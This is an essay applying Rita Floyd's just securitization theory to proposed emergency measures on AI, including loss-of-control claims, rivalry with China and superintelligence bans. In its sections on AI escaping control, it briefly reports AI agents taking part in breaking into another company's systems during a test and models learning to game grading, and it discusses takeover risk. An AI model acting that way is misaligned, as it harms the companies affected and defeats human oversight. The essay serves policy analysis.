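# Rita Floyd's just securitization theory applied to emergency measures on AI

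## What securitization is and Floyd's tests for when it is justified

Just securitization theory is a set of moral tests for emergency politics, devised by Rita Floyd, who teaches conflict and security at the University of Birmingham. When a government says that something threatens the country's survival and that ordinary law cannot cope, the tests are meant to determine whether it has the right to do what it proposes. In the name of security, governments have locked down cities against disease, held terrorism suspects without trial and given their spies access to millions of private emails. Floyd holds that such measures can be justified, but seldom are.

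Floyd uses "securitization" to mean treating an issue as a security threat and responding with security measures. (The term is unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans into securities.) Her question of when securitization is justified is relevant to claims that artificial intelligence endangers a nation or humanity, because the people who make them often ask for more than ordinary regulation. Her own worked cases are terrorism, cyber-attacks, migration, climate change, and infectious disease, so applying her tests to AI extends the theory to a newer case that she did not work through.

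### The Copenhagen School

The concept of securitization comes from Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, who published it in 1995. He developed it with Barry Buzan and others, known as the Copenhagen School, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Its central claim is that a danger becomes a security issue when people label it as one. Floyd lays out the steps in *The Morality of Security* (2019). First, someone, usually a government, declares that a valued thing (the referent object) will perish unless others act at once. This declaration is called the securitizing move. An audience then accepts the claim, perhaps unwillingly. Finally, extraordinary measures are taken, which break rules that would normally hold.

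Almost anything can be a referent object. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the School, lists state sovereignty, ruling ideologies, whole economies, single industries, nations, religious communities, the global climate and local species. The School also took the idea that some speech is action from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and a minister who calls an issue a matter of national security has already begun to change how the state will handle it.

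In a 2022 symposium on Floyd's book, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras traces the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which the United States had proposed. The resolution took the unprecedented step of requiring every member state to adjust its criminal law against terrorist financing. Nearly every government reported its progress within a few months, partly by choice and partly because the resolution was binding.

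Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, which takes an issue out of emergency mode and returns it to ordinary political bargaining. The School recommends it wherever other things are equal. Wæver's main reason is what he calls the "inevitable negative effects" of any securitization: a logic of necessity takes over, choices narrow, and a smaller elite gains power. He also distrusted the associations of the word "security". In *On Security* (1995), he complained that writers who wanted the word to cover more than national defense had no general concept of security and instead stretched the traditional one. When an environmental problem is renamed in this way, people come to see it in military terms, as a threat against which the state is the defender.

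If calling something a security issue helps to make it one, then scholars who write about immigration as a security issue contribute to its securitization, even when they write to object. They usually dealt with this problem by recommending desecuritization.

Floyd recalls in a 2021 interview with Mitja Sardoč, *The ethics of securitisation*, that as a student she first thought it wholly good for the environment to gain security status. Her doctoral research then compared two American presidencies. Under Bill Clinton the environment did become a security issue, and the main result was that the Department of Defense cleaned up its own toxic bases. Under George W. Bush it stopped being one, but instead of returning to ordinary politics it largely dropped off the agenda, because the armed forces had to train for a war on terror and environmental rules were in the way. Ceasing to treat a problem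 as an emergency therefore does not guarantee that anyone deals with it.

Wæver advises critics to ask those who raise the alarm why they call their issue a security issue, and what follows from doing so. Floyd's other complaint, in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), is that this will do little to persuade them. Most people who raise the alarm believe in the danger, and a critic who declines to say whether they are right has little influence over them. The best way to start persuading an official who thinks that immigrants are a threat is to show that they are not.

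### Eleven tests on the model of just war

Floyd keeps the School's description of how securitization happens and asks when it is justified, which the School does not address. She models her answer on the just war tradition, the centuries-old body of thought about when a state may fight, how it must fight and how it should stop. War and securitization both set aside normal restraints to protect something, and both are useful to leaders with other aims, though killing is essential to war and only occasional in securitization. Floyd also adopts the tradition's purpose, which she reads as making war rarer and less destructive.

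Matt McDonald's 2020 review of *The Morality of Security* points out that by borrowing from just war theory, Floyd inherits the standard complaints against it, including that a list of conditions can make the practice it governs look normal and that nobody can be sure of a leader's motives. Brown (2025) argues in *The duty to secure and the Just war* that she chose the wrong branch of the tradition, the analytical one, and that this limits where her ideas apply.

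In plain words, Floyd sets five tests for starting:

1. Just reason: a real danger threatens, with sufficiently high probability, the survival or the essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species or individual people.
2. Just referent: the thing in danger deserves protection, because it meets basic human needs.
3. Right intention: those who securitize sincerely aim to protect the thing they say they are protecting.
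4. Macro-proportionality: they can expect securitization as a whole to do more good than harm.
5. Chance of success: securitization has a better prospect of dealing with the threat than less harmful alternatives have.

Three more govern conduct:

6. Proportionality: the measures suit the threat and aim at that threat only.
7. Necessity: the measures look effective, do as little overall harm as possible, and hurt the referent object less than abandoning securitization would.
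8. Discrimination: the people who carry out the measures respect a limited number of relevant human rights, including those of suspects.

And three govern the ending:

9. Timing: a just securitization stops once the original threat, and any related new one, has gone; an unjust securitization stops immediately.
10. Action: the security language and the security measures end at once, ideally with a public announcement.
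11. Long-term aim: those in charge take restorative steps that fit the case, so that the emergency does not flare up again.

Under the tests for ending securitization, even a government that was right to begin has a duty to stop. Unlike the just war tradition, Floyd's theory has no test of legitimate authority, because Floyd, like the Copenhagen School, allows groups other than states to securitize.

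People pass the just referent test simply by being people. Anything else, including a state, passes only if it meets a minimum of the basic needs of the people inside it (for Floyd, physical health and autonomy) and respects the needs of outsiders. A regime that starves its population therefore has no right to take emergency measures in its own defense, even if the threat to its survival is real.

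Just reason and just referent together make up just cause. In *Just Initiation of Securitization*, Floyd (2019) follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in ranking just cause as the most important principle, because other tests logically depend on it. Right intention means the intention to secure the just cause. Macro-proportionality counts only the good specified in the just cause, so a government cannot count economic growth or party advantage as benefits. Chance of success means the chance of achieving the just cause. If a government sincerely wants to save the country from a plot for which no evidence exists, it has nothing to succeed at, even if its means are cheap and efficient. Securitization that addresses a real threat to a worthy referent object can still fail on intention, harm or chance of success.

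The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale misread the chance-of-success test when she applied the theory, in the symposium, to Black resistance against white supremacy in the United States. She found a just cause, but concluded that a protest movement facing a powerful state would hardly ever pass the test, and that the armed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries would not have passed it either. She proposed loosening the test or dropping it. Floyd answered that the test is comparative. Emergency measures need a better chance of success than milder options or inaction, so a slim chance is enough if the alternatives have none. The uprisings pass on this reading, but the test also becomes easy to pass whenever every option is close to hopeless, which leaves macro-proportionality as the main restraint.

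An actor that passes all five tests for starting may securitize, but does not have to. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, the opening chapter of *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd (2024) argues that the judgment that emergency measures are the best response to a threat to survival is, at this stage, only a forecast. She puts moral value on actors' freedom to choose among responses that could work, and thinks a forecast is too weak to override it. She compares the choice to that of a nurse who works twelve hours instead of eight so that a colleague can attend a funeral, which is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. States also have duties to uphold civil liberties, and these would repeatedly conflict with an obligation to take emergency measures whenever they looked best. Securitization becomes a duty only when milder options have failed, under the conditions that Floyd calls must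 cause.

She concedes that the split is hard to justify, and the appeal to autonomy is the weak part of the argument for it. Free choice plainly matters in a person's life, but it is much less clear that it matters in the same way when a cabinet is choosing how to protect other people.

Floyd expects few securitizations to pass her tests. In her 2019 book she allowed that there might be no real example of a justified one. By the time of the symposium, more than five million people had died of Covid-19, and she thought the success of lockdowns had at least raised the possibility that securitization is sometimes permissible, and perhaps required.

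### What counts as exceptional

Floyd distinguishes emergency measures from ordinary ones by asking what reasonable people would accept in normal times. A measure is exceptional if they would reject it, usually because of the harm it causes or risks. She admits that the concept is "as slippery to grasp as a bar of soap in the bath". Exceptional measures vary with the threat. They include lockdowns, border closures and compulsory vaccination for a disease; detention without trial and mass surveillance for terrorism; and hacking back or temporarily shutting down the internet for a cyber-attack.

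For Floyd, a measure can be exceptional without breaking or suspending the law. In a passage of the 2019 book that de Londras quotes, the exception covers new emergency laws, new emergency powers, and the use of a state's existing security apparatus on problems it has not handled before. A statute that a parliament debates, amends and passes can therefore be an exceptional measure. This is less extreme than an older idea of the exception, associated with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a sovereign sets the law aside and acts alone. The ordinary alternative to securitization is politicization, which relies on laws fit for normal times, whether old or new, and does not involve the military or the traditional security services.

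These descriptions of an exceptional measure can lead to different conclusions. Floyd mentions in the interview with Sardoč that NATO moved medical equipment and built field hospitals during the pandemic. The field hospitals seem exceptional if the term means a security organization working on an unfamiliar problem, but ordinary if it means harm that reasonable people would normally reject. Harm seems the better test where the two differ, because the harm is what needs moral justification.

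Paul Roe, a security scholar at the Central European University, thinks Floyd draws the line between securitization and ordinary politics in the wrong place. He argues that for the Copenhagen School, securitization is abnormal because leaders reach decisions with speed and silence instead of debate. Floyd allows the legislature a role, which leaves nothing abnormal about the process, so she has to locate what is bad about securitization in its results, such as harm to the people the state detains, deports or tortures. But ordinary politics can also produce these results, since a parliament can deliberate at length and then authorize violence. Roe wonders whether she has written a theory of "just harm only".

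Roe adds that a lot of security work harms nobody. In response to a wave of burglaries, the police can arrest the burglars, which Roe calls elimination. Householders can install fences and alarms, which manages the danger without removing its source. Or the city can open youth centers where disaffected young people learn skills that lead to a job, which transforms the relationship that produced the burglaries. In Roe's view, Floyd's theory covers only elimination but treats it as security in general.

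Floyd first replies that Roe's two objections conflict: if her definition is too narrow, it should separate emergency from ordinary politics well enough. This doesn't follow, because a definition can exclude harmless security work and still include harsh ordinary law. Her better answer is that harsh ordinary law involves no securitizing move, since nobody has claimed that survival is at stake. Securitization in her sense requires both that claim and harmful measures. She also denies that process and outcome can be separated as neatly as Roe's argument requires. Roe treats the concentration of power in fewer hands as part of the process, but Floyd argues that it is itself a result of securitization.

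Floyd concedes that her theory does not cover security threats managed through permanent institutions and rules. De Londras had pressed this point using the United Nations' counterterrorism system, which has grown since Resolution 1373 into a set of committees and offices whose mandates always get renewed and whose rules permanently change national law. De Londras argued that a permanent system hardly counts as an emergency, yet this one weakens rights across the world and stifles debate inside states. It is therefore either not securitization at all or a kind that Floyd's theory cannot judge. "Point taken," Floyd writes. She chose the exceptional cases because greater harm needs stronger justification. She doubts that a single theory could cover both kinds, and she suggests that a theory for management would give more weight to procedure, including the audience's consent. The concession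 is large because governments meet many dangers with standing bodies and permanent rules, which can do a good deal of damage without ever becoming exceptional.

### Real threats and constructed ones

Many of Floyd's colleagues object to an earlier requirement, that the threat be real. The Copenhagen School declines to "peek behind" a security claim to see whether the danger exists. McDonald explains that scholars built the framework to study how security acquires its meaning through politics, so an analyst who proposes criteria for "objective" threats seems to have abandoned that aim.

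Floyd answers that the School never denied the existence of threats. Wæver has written that "lots of real threats exist", but he and his colleagues thought it more fruitful to study how people construct them. She keeps their claim that an issue becomes a security issue only when somebody frames it and handles it as one. A virus can be deadly before any minister mentions it, but turning it from a health issue into a security issue is a political act. She adds that only the deadly virus, not the minister's speech, can justify breaking the rules.

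Floyd uses the word "objective" in a weaker sense than her critics fear. She borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between what people would have reason to believe if they knew all the relevant facts and what the available evidence gives them decisive reason to believe, and she adopts the second standard. People learn all the facts only in hindsight, if ever, and by then it is too late to defend anything. She notes that governments use population projections to plan infrastructure years ahead, and nobody expects them to wait until the population has grown. However, the evidence has to approximate the facts, and actors who fail to gather evidence of that quality are culpable.

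By this standard, a securitization can be just even if the threat turns out never to have existed, provided the evidence at the time was good. Sincere fear without evidence does not justify one. Floyd therefore does not seem to be claiming a god's-eye view. Expert judgments about evidence are social products, as a constructivist would point out, but some can still be much better than others, as is the case with population projections.

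Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, raises an objection that is harder to answer because it accepts that real threats exist. Rataj argues that the theory does not account for how complex it is to evaluate them. Floyd often uses the example of climate change, which nearly all academics agree is a real danger. Evaluation is harder when informed people interpret the same evidence differently, and Floyd's definition requires "a sufficiently high probability" without giving a figure.

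## Whether AI gives a just cause for emergency measures

Floyd's probability condition matters a great deal for AI, because informed people disagree about whether the evidence shows a threat to survival. Those who raise the alarm make two claims. One is that AI systems may escape human control, with catastrophic results for everyone. The other is that a rival state, usually China, will pull ahead in AI and use its lead against the nation. Either could be true without the other. Nobody appears to have published an application of Floyd's tests to AI, so any verdict here extends her theory and is not her own.

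### How people have framed AI as a threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They distinguish threat language from risk language. People who use threat language name an adversary, press for urgent action and justify exceptional measures. People who use risk language describe diffuse conditions that could lead to harm, and they usually want precautions and regulation. Only threat language clearly amounts to a securitizing move in Floyd's sense, because people who use risk language mostly want ordinary policy.

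The sharpest contrast is between two official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes the researchers assigned and "regulation" 3.34%. The report mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. Neither document is current, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the two institutions' mandates may explain the difference. They also suspect that the party in power matters, but call the evidence inconclusive.

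Counting codes is a rough method. The militarization code reached 43.7% in a 2020 briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral background papers for legislators. That figure probably reflects the briefing's subject more than any alarm. Such documents also present AI as an opportunity. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, which analyzed 44 influential texts from 2019 to 2025, found this to be one of the three main patterns.

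Scientists and technical organizations mostly present humanity as the thing in danger. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars call securitization on this scale macrosecuritization. By contrast, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

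The political scientist Nathan Sears argued in 2023 that national framings of this kind are the main reason attempts at macrosecuritization have failed. When great powers see an issue as one of national security, rivalry pushes them to put their own power ahead of humanity's survival. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Aschenbrenner of encouraging this. Mutual restraint would protect everyone, but it becomes harder to reach once each side treats the other as the danger.

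Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic. They point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programs for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated a treaty banning such weapons. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find the models harder to steal. They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than which threat a state has in mind and how it responds. This seems right, since two governments have a reason to cooperate if they both fear losing control of AI, but a reason to race if they mainly fear each other.

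*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and argues that similar alarm can also lead to different policies. The spread of alarm is poor evidence that the danger is real. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract AI threats are easier to securitize than familiar commercial uses of AI, because nobody has direct experience that contradicts claims about those threats.

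### Where a threat from AI would originate

Floyd sorts threats by origin. An agent-intended threat is one that somebody deliberately directs at somebody else, such as a terrorist plot. An agent-lacking threat, such as a tsunami or a mosquito-borne disease, does not originate from human agents. An agent-caused threat is an unintended result of what people do. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* she divides agent-caused threats into those that arise from obliviousness, when people do not realize their actions are dangerous, and those from harmful neglect, when the relevant people fail to protect against consequences they could have foreseen.

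The origin of a threat affects what a government has to show. An agent-caused threat requires no hostile intention, but an agent-intended threat exists only if, as Rataj explains, the adversary has both the intention and the capability to attack.

A rival state's plan to use AI against another country would be an agent-intended threat. An AI system that acts against its developers' wishes is harder to classify, but agent-caused fits best, because the danger is an unintended result of what the developers do. It is not agent-lacking, because people built the system. It could be agent-intended if the system counts as an agent with intentions of its own, but Floyd's examples all involve human beings, and whether software can intend anything is disputed. Treating the threat as agent-caused lets a government assess how dangerous a system is without first settling that dispute.

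Floyd counts an outcome as foreseeable if a reasonable person could have foreseen it. She borrows an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which someone shoots an air rifle among trees and injures a stranger. He is to blame even if he honestly thought that nobody else was in the wood. The heads of several leading AI companies would have even less of an excuse, because they signed the 2023 statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

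It is less clear whether the companies' conduct is neglect, because they do put work into safeguards. But Floyd asks whether people fail to protect, not whether they try to. If the safeguards are inadequate and a company keeps building more capable systems anyway, "harmful neglect" seems a fair description. A company may reply, perhaps correctly, that its competitors would carry on without it, but that doesn't make the harm less foreseeable. Calling the conduct harmful neglect presupposes a real danger, so it can't be evidence of one.

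### AI that escapes human control

The harm, if it happened, would be existential in Floyd's sense, which includes the loss of a thing's essential character even if nobody dies. Extinction would qualify, and so would a future in which people lived comfortably but machines made every important decision, because autonomy is one of the two basic human needs in her theory. Fraud, biased software and lost jobs are serious but would not qualify unless they became bad enough to destroy a social order that people depend on. Humanity also qualifies as a referent object, since it is made up of people.

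The hard part is estimating the probability of harm. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues ends that its developers did not intend.) In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

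METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into another company's systems during a test in July. This makes a loss of control more plausible, though breaking into one company's systems falls far short of overpowering humanity.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His view is compatible with METR's review, because METR was judging the models of last July and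 Christiano was forecasting what later ones might do. If the risk is low mostly because models have limited capabilities, that protection lasts only until they become more capable.

Sceptics object that talk of catastrophe is speculation, that it distracts from the harm AI already does, and that it is already locking governments into bad policy. The press articles in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's collection that reject the catastrophic view still call for firm action on what their writers consider the real risks. The complaint about policy has no bearing on just cause, because the danger could be real even if the complaint is correct. The charge of speculation does bear on just cause, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate, whereas the population projections that Floyd treats as good enough evidence have long been checked against results.

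The sensible reading of "sufficiently high" is that the probability of harm can be well below even odds, but the evidence must still support a definite danger. People would refuse to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and the risk of extinction falls on everyone. But if the required probability kept falling as the stakes rose, almost any story about the end of the world would give a just cause, however thin the evidence. A threshold that falls this way would also count the same harm twice, because Floyd weighs the size of the harm later, under macro-proportionality.

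Timing makes this harder because Floyd's wordings differ. In the interview *The ethics of securitisation*, she requires a "current" objective existential threat. The fuller definition in her 2019 book, which she repeats in the 2022 symposium, mentions probability but not timing. She describes the interview version as "much abbreviated", so the fuller one should probably carry more weight. In the book, she also addresses future threats directly by discussing whether pre-emptive securitization is permissible, and Roe points out that she considers preventive war as a comparison.

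Just war theorists usually distinguish pre-emption, which responds to an imminent attack, from prevention, which responds to a danger that may grow later, and they are far more suspicious of prevention. Roe's example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows why. The United States and Britain acted partly because Saddam Hussein might acquire weapons and partly because unknown terrorists might then get hold of them.

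The hypothetical cases in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* suggest a workable reading of "current", in which a threat qualifies if its source already exists and is active, even if the harm lies in the future. In one case, reliable intelligence indicates that terrorist cells are planning attacks on a country they have not yet struck. In another, a hostile state that has been manipulating elections across a region threatens an election two months away. Floyd says that both could satisfy her tests for starting securitization.

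AI only partly matches these cases. Companies are working hard to build more capable systems, so the source of the danger is more than a possibility. But METR judged that the models it examined were not yet capable enough to pose much risk of catastrophe, which makes them unlike a terrorist cell with a plan. However, waiting is unusually risky, because people who had lost control of AI might be unable to respond. Floyd has mentioned a related idea from Wæver, that securitizing climate change now may avoid harsher measures later.

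The loss-of-control claim therefore meets the criteria for harm and referent object, and comes close to meeting those for probability and timing but does not clearly do so. A government that seriously checked Christiano's reasoning and found it sound could reasonably conclude that it had a just cause. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence suggest that more checking is needed. That is a poor reason to do nothing, since Floyd holds actors culpable if they fail to gather good enough evidence.

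### A rival state's lead

Floyd's examples of an existential threat to a liberal democracy are a neighbor that may invade and annex it, and domestic forces that want to turn it into a dictatorship. Falling behind in a technology is not such a threat by itself. Anyone who says that a rival's lead in AI threatens the nation has to show that the lead gives the rival the power to conquer or subvert the country, and that the rival intends to use that power.

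Neither link is easy to prove. Floyd suggests judging others' intentions by "comparing what they say with what they do" and then measuring their capability by factors such as weapons, military budgets and available fighters. Rataj objects that states can misread each other even when they do this carefully. In a security dilemma, two states that want only to be safe both arm themselves, and each takes the other's weapons as proof of aggression. Rataj draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that hostile acts can come from fear of loss as easily as from hope of gain.

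AI makes a state's intentions and capability harder to judge. A government that invests heavily in AI might be planning conquest, might fear a country that is ahead of it, or might just want economic growth. Its capability is hard to measure because the same model can write software for a bank or for a missile, and outsiders cannot count algorithms the way they count tanks. Jervis looked for a willingness to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand, and intelligence services can at least look for that. A concrete plan to use AI in an invasion would be far stronger evidence of aggressive intent than heavy investment.

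The claim is even weaker on timing when the country making it is ahead, because the rival's lead and how the rival would use it are then both forecasts. If such forecasts were enough, every democracy that trailed in AI would have a just cause against whichever country led, including allies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that states may be tempted to attack a competitor's data centers before it gains an insurmountable advantage. Floyd aims to make securitization rarer, so she seems very unlikely to accept a premise that would bring so many countries so close to such attacks.

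Whether the cause is just also depends on what is being protected. In the symposium, Floyd says that only democratic states can be just referent objects, because only they protect their citizens' autonomy. A functioning democracy therefore merits protection from a rival armed with AI. An authoritarian government may take emergency measures to protect its people, but not to save its own regime. Aschenbrenner's "free world" might qualify as a group of such democracies.

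A threat to national primacy in AI cannot by itself give a just cause for emergency measures. Trump's 2019 executive order on AI includes a plan to protect the "United States Advantage" in the technology, but an advantage is not among the orders, ecosystems, species and individuals that Floyd says can be under existential threat. Primacy is a country's position relative to others. Britain lost its primacy in the twentieth century and remained a democracy whose people could meet their needs. Defenders of primacy may be right that it keeps the country safe, but then the referent object is the country, and they have to show that losing the lead would endanger its survival or its essential character.

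AI is also often the proposed remedy, which complicates the question. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Floyd's nearest precedent is a technology that might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In *Solar Geoengineering*, Floyd (2023) treats its use as an exceptional security measure against climate change, and thinks that even a single state may sometimes be permitted to deploy it, despite grave risks. A dangerous technology can therefore be part of a just securitization. But the justification comes from the threat it is meant to counter, and a rival's future use of AI is much harder to establish than a warming climate.

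The claim about rival states could give a just cause in the narrow case where good intelligence showed that a hostile state had both the means and the intention to use AI to destroy a democracy. The general claim that the nation must stay ahead does not give a just cause.

### Right intention

Even with a just cause, those who securitize must sincerely aim to protect what they say they are protecting. Floyd notes that critics questioned the sincerity of Covid-19 measures in illiberal states, whose governments they suspected of mainly wanting to strengthen their own legitimacy or extend their control over society. With AI, suspicion has fallen on the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would restrict his own company and its leading competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called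 the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control, for instance because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

Floyd calls the worst case "agent-benefiting" securitization, in which the main beneficiary is whoever securitizes and not the referent object. If Sacks is right, Anthropic would benefit from the law, but it might not benefit most, and Amodei could still be sincere, since people can profit from a rule and also believe in the danger behind it. Comparing what people say with what they do is useful here too, but the results are mixed. A company that warns of catastrophe while building more capable models gives grounds to doubt its sincerity. Asking for rules that would slow down its own work gives some grounds to believe it, but less if the rules would hurt its competitors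 more.

Amodei cannot pass laws, so at most he is making a securitizing move. If the government acted on it with emergency measures, the government's intention would matter most. A company with mixed motives might persuade officials with honest ones, so its commercial interest is mainly a reason for the officials to get their evidence from someone else. But the two claims about AI also make it tempting for a government to invoke the survival of humanity to hold back foreign laboratories while it hurries its own along. A government that did this would fail the test of right intention even if the danger of losing control were real.

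## Whether emergency measures on AI would be proportionate and work better than ordinary law

A government with a just cause and honest motives still has to show that emergency measures would do more good than harm, and that milder ones would not work as well. Even if the danger from AI is real and probable enough to give a just cause, Floyd's tests cover only exceptional measures, and some of the best-known proposals on AI look like ordinary law.

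### Which proposals are exceptional

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd says that an issue is politicized, roughly, when actors "do what they usually do" about that type of problem. By this standard, most of Amodei's November 2026 plan is ordinary. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Drug companies already have to test their products and wait for approval. The power to block training is the most intrusive item, but a regulator that refuses a license does much the same thing. The power would become exceptional if, say, an intelligence agency used it in secret and the company could not appeal.

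Calling something a security threat does not make the measures taken against it exceptional. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 British lawmakers wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to have that status. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign, asks for regulation, guardrails and investment in British AI. Floyd describes a similar case in climate change, which governments and the United Nations have called a security threat since 2007 without taking emergency measures.

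A ban is harder to classify. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, published a draft called the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the version before Parliament. The draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and fines for companies of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the destruction of the offending models.

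These penalties are severe, but similar ones already exist. British law allows life imprisonment for making chemical weapons, and the Online Safety Act allows fines on the same scale for internet companies. An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders provides for up to 20 years in prison, which Global News's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a parliament debates and passes a ban, and leaves inspectors, police and courts to enforce it, the result looks like ordinary criminal law. Floyd's theory may then not apply, however often the ban's supporters say that survival is at stake.

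Parts of ControlAI's draft do seem to go beyond ordinary politics. A minister could issue a renewable "emergency direction" ordering a company that has broken no law to stop work for up to six months. The government would also have to prepare plans that coordinate the armed forces and the intelligence services, which Floyd excludes from ordinary politics. The draft also covers much more than superintelligence. It would ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the design and training of other AI systems without a person approving each stage, again with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

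Whether reasonable people would reject a life sentence for that research depends on what they believe about AI. In the symposium, Floyd says that "normal times" are times without the relevant threat. Taken literally, this definition makes almost any strict prohibition exceptional, including the one on chemical weapons, since nobody would accept life sentences for making harmless chemicals. A more sensible test seems to be whether a state uses measures of this type against comparable dangers. By that test, the core of the ban is ordinary, while the emergency directions and military planning are exceptional.

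Whether a ban counts as ordinary law also matters for the emergency measures that Floyd's theory does cover. If a ban is ordinary law, it is one of the less harmful alternatives that those measures have to work better than.

### Weighing costs against extinction

When the danger is human extinction, a measure can do almost any amount of harm and still pass the test of macro-proportionality. To use invented numbers, a measure that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% in a world of 8 billion people saves 80 million lives in expectation. A government could cause a worldwide depression or even kill ten million people to achieve this, and the expected benefit would still outweigh the harm.

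But the same multiplication applies when a measure backfires. A ban might raise the risk by driving developers to countries with weaker safeguards, and a one-point rise would mean 80 million more expected deaths. If a government thinks a one-point rise is as likely as a one-point cut, the expected benefit is zero, and even a small harm counts decisively against the measure. So even when the stakes are high, the government needs evidence that the measure would lower the risk.

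Whether emergency measures are proportionate also depends on whether we should count benefits that people never receive. Sobel himself told Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Floyd limits which benefits count but does not limit harms in the same way. A government that forbids research into a drug does more than fail to help, and a patient who would otherwise have lived has a real complaint, even if merely failing to invent the drug would arguably harm nobody. It seems right to count the benefits that a ban prevents, discounted for the chance that they would never have arrived.

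This can change the verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ban delays medicines that would have saved 10 million people. The ban easily passes if it cuts the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it fails, because it saves only 8 million expected lives. Nobody can currently measure the risk to within a tenth of a percentage point.

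Floyd's tests for conduct restore some limits on emergency measures. The necessity test requires the least harmful option overall, so it rules out mass surveillance if inspections of data centers would work as well. But if surveillance works slightly better, and each tenth of a percentage point of risk counts as 8 million lives, a government can argue that surveillance causes less harm overall. The discrimination test is a firmer limit because it protects a few human rights regardless of the overall harm. Floyd adds in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that the rules of conduct are just as strict when securitization is a duty. Torture remains wrong even then, although extreme duress may sometimes excuse the person who commits it.

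### When a slim chance is enough

Floyd's success test compares an emergency measure's chance of averting the threat with that of less harmful options. A measure with a 10% chance passes if the less harmful options have a 5% chance. For the same reason, even a nearly hopeless slave uprising can pass.

Wolfendale, who raised the case of the uprisings, considered counting the assertion of human dignity as a kind of success, but rejected this because nobody could measure the chance of achieving it. Floyd was more receptive, citing the philosopher Daniel Statman, who argues that victims who resist a stronger aggressor reaffirm their honor even if they lose. On this view, their resistance at least partly succeeds.

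In her later book, Floyd accepts a limit that the philosopher Helen Frowe places on that argument. Frowe argues that people may risk themselves for honor, but a state that fights a hopeless war also kills bystanders, and it can justify their deaths only if it has a good prospect of success. Floyd concludes that a relative advantage is enough as long as the measure is also proportionate. A government therefore could not defend a harmful and useless ban on AI as a noble gesture.

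With AI, however, proportionality does little to rule out emergency measures that are unlikely to work. Using the same invented population, a 10% chance of removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth 8 million expected lives, and the 5% option is worth 4 million. A stricter and probably better comparison would weigh only the extra 4 million lives against the extra harm the emergency measure does. Even this comparison would permit a lot of harm, and it works only if a government can tell a 10% chance from a 5% one.

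### An enforced ban on superintelligence

A national ban is unlikely to succeed by itself. ControlAI's draft would punish only work done in the United Kingdom, and Berger told Ahmed that the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. The main hope is that a British ban would lead to an international one, which the draft would oblige the government to seek. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states, and that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

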